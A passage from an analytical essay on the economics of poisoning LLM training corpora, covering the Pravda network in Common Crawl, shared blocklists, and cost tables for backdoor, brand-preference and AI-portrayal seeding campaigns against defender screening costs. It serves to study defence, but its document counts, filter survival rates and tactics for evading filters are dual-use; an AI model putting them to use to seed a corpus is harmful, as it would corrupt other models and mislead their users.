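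The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News is also hard to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that being in the archive isn't enough to get text into training. That may be so, but models mostly recite text that appears many times in their training data. The archive had at least 17 copies of the one RT article, other websites may have had more, and companies send press releases to many news sites at once. If most of the 10,000 Doppelgänger pages were different articles, Llama could have been trained on them and learned some of their claims without being able to recite any of the articles. Asking the model about claims that only those pages made could test this.

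DFRLab recommends auditing archives like Common Crawl so that developers can remove harmful text before training. It thinks smaller developers and those who release their models' weights need these audits most, because they rely more on public data and tend to filter it less.

### A cheap scan with an expensive ingredient

Nicolo Brandizzi, who has worked on training data for a European language model, had already scanned the archive by himself. In *The Digital Poisoners*, he describes checking 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against a list of 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. The scan took 1,482 hours of processor time, or about $74 at an assumed five cents an hour. Running a language model over the same documents would cost far more.

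His results show why a reliable list is worth much more than the scan. He found nearly 2 million matching documents for 2024, but his counts start in 2013, a decade before the network began. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have long-established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the matches probably include a lot of ordinary journalism. He estimated that only about 2.7 percent were hardcore propaganda.

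Brandizzi also found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron corpus and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He thinks this may mean sophisticated filters miss subtle propaganda. But if many of the matches were real newspaper articles, a good filter should have rated them highly.

### Why each developer waits

Suppose investigating campaigns and screening new crawls cost $2 million a year, mostly in wages, and the results are worth $500,000 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $5 million, but none of them would pay $2 million alone.

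The work may go undone even if it is worth $3 million to each developer, because each would rather have somebody else pay, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. A developer that pays ends up $1 million ahead. A developer that waits ends up $3 million ahead if anyone else pays and gains nothing otherwise, so waiting and paying are equally good on average when the chance of somebody else paying is one in three. In the equilibrium where all developers behave alike, two developers would each wait two-thirds of the time, and the chance that neither pays is 44 percent. With ten developers, each waits about 96 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 64 percent.

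Real companies can talk to one another, and if ten of them split the bill, each would pay only $200,000. They would still have to decide who gets the results. If the group published them, a company could stop paying and still use them. If the group shared them only with members, it would exclude the small developers that DFRLab thinks are most at risk, unless it let those developers join for free.

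A developer is also less likely to lose customers over a fault that its rivals share. If every assistant repeats the same false story, the error gives customers no reason to switch. A developer that screens its own data well may prefer to keep its findings private and advertise a more reliable model.

Common Crawl could do the screening for everyone, but it has only about 18 staff and gets most of its money from its founder's family foundation. Its director has said running it costs "millions of dollars", according to PPC Land, so an extra $2 million a year would strain its budget. The largest AI companies could easily afford that amount. Governments and donors already pay for some of the investigation through VIGINUM and DFRLab, but neither controls what a developer does with the findings.

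Secrecy makes cooperation even harder. Developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and some are fighting lawsuits over copied text. AIAL found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources in dispute. A developer that told its rivals about 300 seeded comments from a particular forum would be admitting that it had collected the forum's comments.

As a result, a developer that finds one suspicious site can't find out whether its rivals have seen ten more on the same server. Developers also can't compare how much of a known campaign each of their filters removed to see which filters work. They could partly solve this by sending suspicious domains to an intermediary that kept the senders anonymous. A domain name shows that a developer's crawler found the site, but not that the developer trained on it.

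### Pools that already exist

Email providers have shared blocklists since the 1990s. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's address on a list that somebody else maintains. Spamhaus, one of the best-known maintainers, gives small users free access and charges large ones, which would also be a sensible way to pay for a list of seeding networks. In a 2006 study, Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster found that about 80 percent of the spam they had collected came from machines on at least one of eight lists, which left the rest for other filters to catch.

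Millions of email users see the spam that gets through and report it, often within hours, so the maintainers quickly learn what they have missed. Nobody reads a training corpus that way, so a list of seeding networks would depend on a few investigators, who would mostly find large or careless networks.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, now run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The hashes let each member recognize a file another member has found without exchanging the file itself. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them during upload. It added hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions to the database.

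Those numbers show that matching can stop copies on a huge scale, and that people altered the video hundreds of times to get past it. The numbers cover only Facebook's own systems, so they don't measure how much the pool helped the other members. For training data, hashes would have the same weakness as deduplication, since they wouldn't match newly written text.

Corpus builders already share one finding of this kind. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst maintain a dataset of the Pravda network's articles, sites and sources, which they update hourly. DFRLab used this dataset for the audit, and anyone can download all of it for free from CheckFirst's *Pravda dashboard*. The dataset covers only one network, and developers rarely say whether they use it.

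### One target and one set of mistakes

Sharing a filter gives seeders a single target to study. Suppose ten developers each have their own filter, and each filter independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a given campaign. The campaign has a 65 percent chance of getting past at least one filter, but almost no chance of getting past all ten. If the developers all use one equally good filter, the chance that the campaign affects any model falls to 10 percent, but if it affects one, it affects all ten. The average number of affected models is one in both cases.

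Pooling helps on average only if the shared filter is better than the separate ones or if developers use it in addition to their own. A developer with both filters would miss the campaign 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent. Some developers would probably drop their own filters to save money, as *OPEN-1B* did when it relied on earlier pipelines.

Developers can also share findings without sharing the detector. A network's owner can learn from a list of blocked domains which sites to replace, but not how they were found. Delaying publication until after a crawl would give the owner less time to react. A secret list would be harder to study, but it couldn't stay secret for long if the pool admitted many small developers.

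Mistakes in a shared filter spread as widely as good findings. C4's builders removed every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities, and so also removed harmless writing from gay and transgender communities. Baack notes that builders of popular filtered versions of Common Crawl didn't update their methods after publication, even when criticized, so every developer that reused C4 was missing the same writing. Similarly, a shared list of "Pravda" domains that mistakenly included the Slovak daily Pravda could remove the newspaper from the training data of dozens of models.

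Pool managers can reduce this danger by publishing the evidence for each entry, letting site owners appeal and giving entries an expiry date. A shared public list might be easier to correct than private ones, because a newspaper can't challenge an entry it doesn't know about. The correction would still come too late for models already trained.

### Whether the archive should judge

Common Crawl has long preferred to let its users decide what content to filter out. Its director told Baack that a researcher who measures hate speech needs an archive that contains it, and that anyone who wants to change a model's behavior should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". The same reasoning applies to propaganda, since DFRLab couldn't have counted the Pravda pages in the archive if Common Crawl had refused to save them.

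Common Crawl does make an exception for spam. In 2011 it doubted whether it should remove spam, because people who build spam filters need examples. By the time of Baack's study, its staff were intervening manually to keep the crawler out of mazes of junk pages, which could otherwise take over a crawl. They did this to protect the crawler and didn't have to judge whether the pages were true.

Removing pages afterwards wouldn't achieve much. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to accusations in *The Atlantic* that it had misled publishers, Common Crawl explains that it can't edit its archive files after publishing them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but the text stays in the old files. Common Crawl also says that some AI companies donate money but that no donor controls what it collects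 or removes, so a group of developers couldn't simply pay it to delete a network.

Labels would fit Common Crawl's principles better. Its *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes labels that show which pages meet a quality standard developed by IBM and which cover subjects such as medicine or technology. Users decide how to use the labels. Common Crawl could publish similar ones for sites that investigators have linked to a hidden network, along with the investigators' names and evidence. Because the labels are separate files, it could label old crawls without editing them.

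Common Crawl doesn't appear to have announced such a plan. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, lists work on neglected languages, open standards and tools for researchers, but doesn't mention seeding. In the same month, the archive published a guide for marketers on getting their sites into the crawl. Burns (2026) wrote in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." The guide may help honest publishers who have blocked the crawler by accident, but it may also help seeders.

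The archive has also become easier to inspect. In May 2026 Common Crawl opened its data to tools that run in a web browser, and a search consultant has since built a free one that shows how many pages each monthly crawl took from a given domain. An investigator or the owner of a suspicious site can now check in minutes whether the site has reached the archive.

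## Attacker and defender costs compared

Nobody seems to have published a full price for seeding a training corpus or for defending one. Researchers have measured document counts, filters and computing fairly well, but wages and the price of placing text on suitable sites are still guesses. Putting the measurements and guesses into the cost formula shows which guesses affect the total most.

### Three campaigns

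Three hypothetical seeders have different aims. The first wants to plant a simple backdoor in a pretrained model of up to 13 billion parameters. The second wants to shift a small pretrained model ten points toward a company that few people write about. The third wants models to portray AI as trustworthy, and hopes to match the result of Tice and colleagues, who made an assistant choose misaligned actions 24 points less often by adding favorable text late in training.

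| Input | Cheap case | Expensive case | Source or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the backdoor | 250 | 250 | Experiment by Souly and colleagues |
| Documents for the preference | 50 (assumed) | 10,000 | Lowest dose for the largest model that Graf and colleagues seeded, with famous brands |
| Documents for the portrayal of AI | 750,000 | 7.5 million | Late and full doses in *Alignment Pretraining* |
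| Share of attempts that get in | 4% | 0.4% (assumed) | Simulated comments; the expensive case assumes that moderators and missed crawls cost another nine-tenths |
| Writing one document | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents | False medical articles by Alber and colleagues |
| Placing one document | 1 cent (assumed) | 40 cents (assumed) | A $19 or an $800 domain that holds 2,000 pages |
| Fixed cost | $1,000 (assumed) | $20,000 (assumed) | Software, plus wages for a few days or a few months |

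The next table starts with every input at its cheap value and then makes one input expensive at a time.

| | Backdoor | Preference | Portrayal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything cheap | $1,080 | $1,020 | $235,000 |
| More documents needed | $1,080 | $4,100 | $2.3 million |
| Fewer attempts get in | $1,800 | $1,160 | $2.3 million |
| Placing costs 40 cents | $3,500 | $1,500 | $7.5 million |
| Fixed cost is $20,000 | $20,100 | $20,000 | $254,000 |
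| Everything expensive | $45,200 | $1.03 million | $755 million |

In the cheap case, writing and placing all the text for the backdoor costs $79, so wages and software make up nearly all of the total cost. The price of placement matters most for the portrayal of AI. For the preference, the biggest uncertainty is the number of documents, which differs 200-fold between the two cases. If 50 documents were enough, the cost in the expensive case would fall from about a million dollars to $25,000. An experiment on obscure subjects would therefore improve this estimate more than better price data.

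Even the backdoor's figure of 250 documents is uncertain. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed and got success rates from 3 to 80 percent, depending on which examples they chose. A developer who rewrites web text would also raise the attacker's costs a great deal, because rewriting destroys nearly all gibberish. The cheap backdoor would then cost about $7,500 and the expensive one more than $2 million.

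The preference estimate covers only the pretrained model. Since fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the brand experiment, this kind of seeding may not be able to move a finished assistant's preference by ten points at any price.

The high cost estimate for the portrayal of AI is not a realistic budget, because it requires placing 1.9 billion pages, about as many as Common Crawl saves in a month. If the text has to make up 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, as it did in the full dose, the attacker would need about 205 million documents in the corpus. With low-cost values for everything else, that would cost $64 million and require placing five billion pages.

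A seeder with a favorable message can spend much less by offering documents to developers as a labeled dataset, as Silverbook did with his novels. Writing 750,000 documents costs less than $1,900, and each developer then decides once whether to include them. Somebody who wants models to expect treacherous AI can't do this, since few developers would accept such a dataset.

### What a developer pays

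The developer in this comparison trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion documents. The table uses the computing prices from earlier sections and an assumed value of $1 billion for the whole corpus.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the corpus | $16,000 | $84,000 |
| Honest text deleted by mistake | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Correcting a fault after training | $4,900 | $240,000 |
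| Staff for a year (assumed) | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Total | $231,000 | $3.3 million |

In the low estimate, the developer flags documents with a small classifier, checks them with a larger model, and then deletes only 100,000 honest documents. In the high estimate, the developer uses a better first detector and deletes all 10 million flagged documents. For correction, the developer adds corrective documents in the low estimate and repeats midtraining in the high one. The low staff figure is a tenth of the high one because it assumes that ten developers share a team.

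Seeders spend less on a backdoor than developers spend looking for one. The developer's cheapest defense costs as much as about 210 of the cheapest backdoor campaigns, or five of the most expensive. But this gap is a poor way to decide who has the advantage, because the defense adds between 0.3 and 4.6 percent to the roughly $73 million the developer spends on computing for the training run.

For decades, email spam has cost its recipients far more than it has earned its senders. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio would be higher because the costs cover only one country. Email remained useful anyway, and Rao and Reiley add that the losses would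 have been much larger if firms hadn't invested in filters. A defender can be right to spend far more than the attacker if the spending prevents enough harm, but nobody has a good estimate of the harm that defending against seeding would prevent.

### Filters that developers buy anyway

Developers already filter their text to get better models, so some of the defense is free. In the comment simulation, the seeder had to post about 25 comments for each one that got through extraction and filtering. Without those losses, the text for a backdoor would cost $3 instead of $79 at the low placement price, and $101 instead of about $2,500 at the high one. Ordinary filtering therefore adds the most cost for seeders who need a lot of text. It adds at most a few thousand dollars to a backdoor campaign, but between $225,000 and $7.2 million to even the smaller campaign about AI.

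This protection may not last, because developers choose their filters by how well the resulting models perform. If a looser filter produced a better model, a developer would probably adopt it, making seeding cheaper without intending to weaken the defense.

Some defenses against seeding also look fairly cheap. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to flag new comments. By their counts, about 0.8 percent of crawled pages have such open comment sections. If comments make up a tenth of the text on those pages, deleting all of them would cost the developer about $770,000 of the assumed $1 billion. That would almost completely close the easiest route for comment seeding. Seeders could still register accounts or publish their own pages, but this would cost them more.

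### When the corpus grows or the filter improves

If the developer doubles the corpus, a backdoor seeder's costs don't rise, as far as anyone has measured. The two belief campaigns might need up to twice as much text, depending on how much of the new text covers their subject. The developer's screening cost doubles, but so does the cost of training on the text, so screening stays the same fraction of the total. Staff costs needn't rise much.

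The extra text may even help the seeder, depending on where it comes from. If a developer adds another year of crawls, old seeded pages get another chance to be included. A seeded page also becomes more likely to be included if the developer starts accepting pages that its filter used to reject. Doubling that probability would halve the number of attempts a seeder needs.

A better filter raises the seeder's costs, and it can drive out a seeder who needs a profit well before it catches everything. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that attackers suffer from false positives as well, because they waste effort on targets that yield nothing. Let *C* be the cost of an attack, *G* the net gain from a successful one and *d* the share of targets that would pay. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

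*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

For a seeder, *d* is the inclusion probability. At 4 percent, each included document has to be worth 24 times the cost of an attempt, and at 0.4 percent, 249 times that cost. A marketer who gains $10 from each included document could afford about 40 cents per attempt at the higher probability but only 4 cents at the lower. Herley excludes two cases: an attack that costs nothing, and an attacker with unlimited resources who places unlimited value on each success. Volunteers who automate their posting come close to the first, and a determined government may come close to the second.

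The developer also loses more honest documents as it catches more seeded ones, and this loss may be the most expensive part of the contest. Suppose a detector, given one seeded and one honest document, scores the seeded one higher 99 percent of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, as in Herley's examples, catching 90 percent of the seeded documents means deleting about 2 percent of the honest ones. Catching 95 percent means deleting 5 percent, and catching 99 percent means deleting 17 percent.

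Moving from 90 to 95 percent doubles the number of attempts the seeder needs. With the existing filters in place, that costs a backdoor seeder an extra $780 to $25,000, depending on the price of placement. The developer loses another 2.8 percent of its honest text, worth about $28 million at the assumed value. Much of that text may be junk, but nearly all of it would have to be junk for the move to cost the developer less than the seeder.

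The estimate of the developer's costs above is based on a far better detector, one that catches 99 percent of seeded documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. If the scores for each group follow a bell curve, this detector would have to give the seeded document the higher score in more than 99.99 percent of pairs of one seeded and one unseeded document. A detector that judges only writing style seems unlikely to be this accurate, but one that looks for a repeated trigger phrase or a shared server might be, because hardly any unseeded documents have those features.

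*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost for the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. For instance, a spammer won't edit an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

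A seeder can satisfy a filter's rule about symbols by adding ordinary words in a single revision, a fixed cost that barely changes the total. If a filter instead requires links from independent sites, the seeder has to spend money on each site. A developer should therefore prefer a filter that is expensive to satisfy, even if it catches slightly fewer documents at first.

### More seeders and more developers

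A developer can check for every known kind of seeding in one pass over the corpus, so screening for ten backdoor campaigns costs no more than screening for one. With more campaigns, investigators would have more networks to trace, but each flag would be more likely to be right. If both sides paid the lowest prices, about 210 seeders would together spend as much as one developer.

But the developer's staff costs recur every year, because it would need to revise its detector as seeders change their methods. Spam filters have a similar problem. Dalvi and colleagues note that they can deteriorate quickly after deployment as spammers learn to beat them, and that people then have to rebuild them by hand. Their own filter, which tried to anticipate evasion, did much better than a standard one in their experiments.

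Seeders who promote rival companies can also make each other's work harder. Backdoor seeders don't compete in this way, because each can choose a different trigger. According to *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, better email filters remove other spammers' messages, so a message that gets through has less competition for the reader's attention and is worth more to its sender. The article cites models in which better filtering leads spammers to send more email in total.

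Something similar could happen with seeded beliefs, if a model's opinion follows the balance of text on a subject. Suppose a corpus has 100 honest pages about a small company's product and 900 pages from rival seeders. A seeder who wants half of the text on the product needs 1,000 documents. If a new filter removes 90 percent of all seeded text, only 90 rival pages remain, and the seeder needs 190 documents to get through. Each now takes ten times as many attempts, but the total rises only from 1,000 to 1,900. If the rivals respond by posting more, much of this relief disappears, and the total amount of seeded text on the web grows.

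Having more developers helps the seeder, who can reach all of them with the same page. If ten developers each pay the high estimate of $3.3 million, their defenses cost $33 million in total. They could save $18 million of that by sharing the work their staff do.

But a page that enters one corpus may not enter another. At the survival rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found for Poison Fountain's text, getting 250 documents into C4 would take about 500 pages, while FineWeb would take 1,900 and DCLM 250,000. Reaching all three would therefore take as many pages as reaching DCLM alone. A seeder who will settle for any model needs only enough pages to get through the weakest filter, but a developer with a strict filter keeps most of its protection however other developers filter their data.

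Small developers are likely to have the weakest defenses, because investigators and detectors cost about the same however many customers a company has. Reiley and Rao (2012) say in a working version of *The Economics of Spam* that economies of scale in spam prevention helped to concentrate the email business among a few providers. Seeding could give large AI developers a similar advantage unless small ones can use shared findings.

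### Who moves first

Souly and colleagues argue that defenders benefit from moving last, but with spam the attacker usually moves last. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues analyze, the spammer knows exactly how the existing filter works before choosing what to send. Lowd and Meek call this perfect knowledge "unrealistic" in *Adversarial Learning* and study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to get past it. A spammer can do this by sending test messages to their own account, but a corpus seeder who faces a private filter can't test documents this way.

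According to Herley, an attacker with few good targets has to pick them accurately to make money, but can only learn to do so by finding many. Likewise, a seeder could save a great deal by posting only on sites that survive filtering, but first has to find out which sites those are. Developers make this easier when they publish a corpus and its filters. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* describes the same problem with spam, where defenders spend heavily to identify it while spammers see for free which messages the filters stop. If a developer replaces a public filter with a private one, what seeders learned from the old filter may not apply to the new one.

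Slow learning matters less to a backdoor seeder than to other seeders. When all the text costs $79, the seeder can skip the learning and post ten times the estimated amount. Posting that much extra would cost millions in a campaign that needs 750,000 documents.

The seeder's pages also stay in the archive, where better detectors can catch them later, but a developer that reuses an old filtered corpus trains again on the ones its filter missed. Suppose that 400 seeded documents get into this year's corpus and the developer trains one model a year for five years. If it filters the raw crawls again each year with a detector that misses a quarter as many documents as the year before, 100 remain in the second year, too few for the backdoor in the 250-document experiment, and the seeder gets one working backdoor for $1,080. If the developer reuses this year's filtered corpus, all 400 documents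 go into all five models, and the price per backdoor falls to $216.

Moving last therefore helps only developers who rescreen the data, not those who use C4 or FineWeb unchanged. At the prices above, rescreening 10 billion documents would cost $16,000 to $84,000 in computing. That is a small fraction of the cost of training a large model, but it could exceed a small developer's entire training budget.
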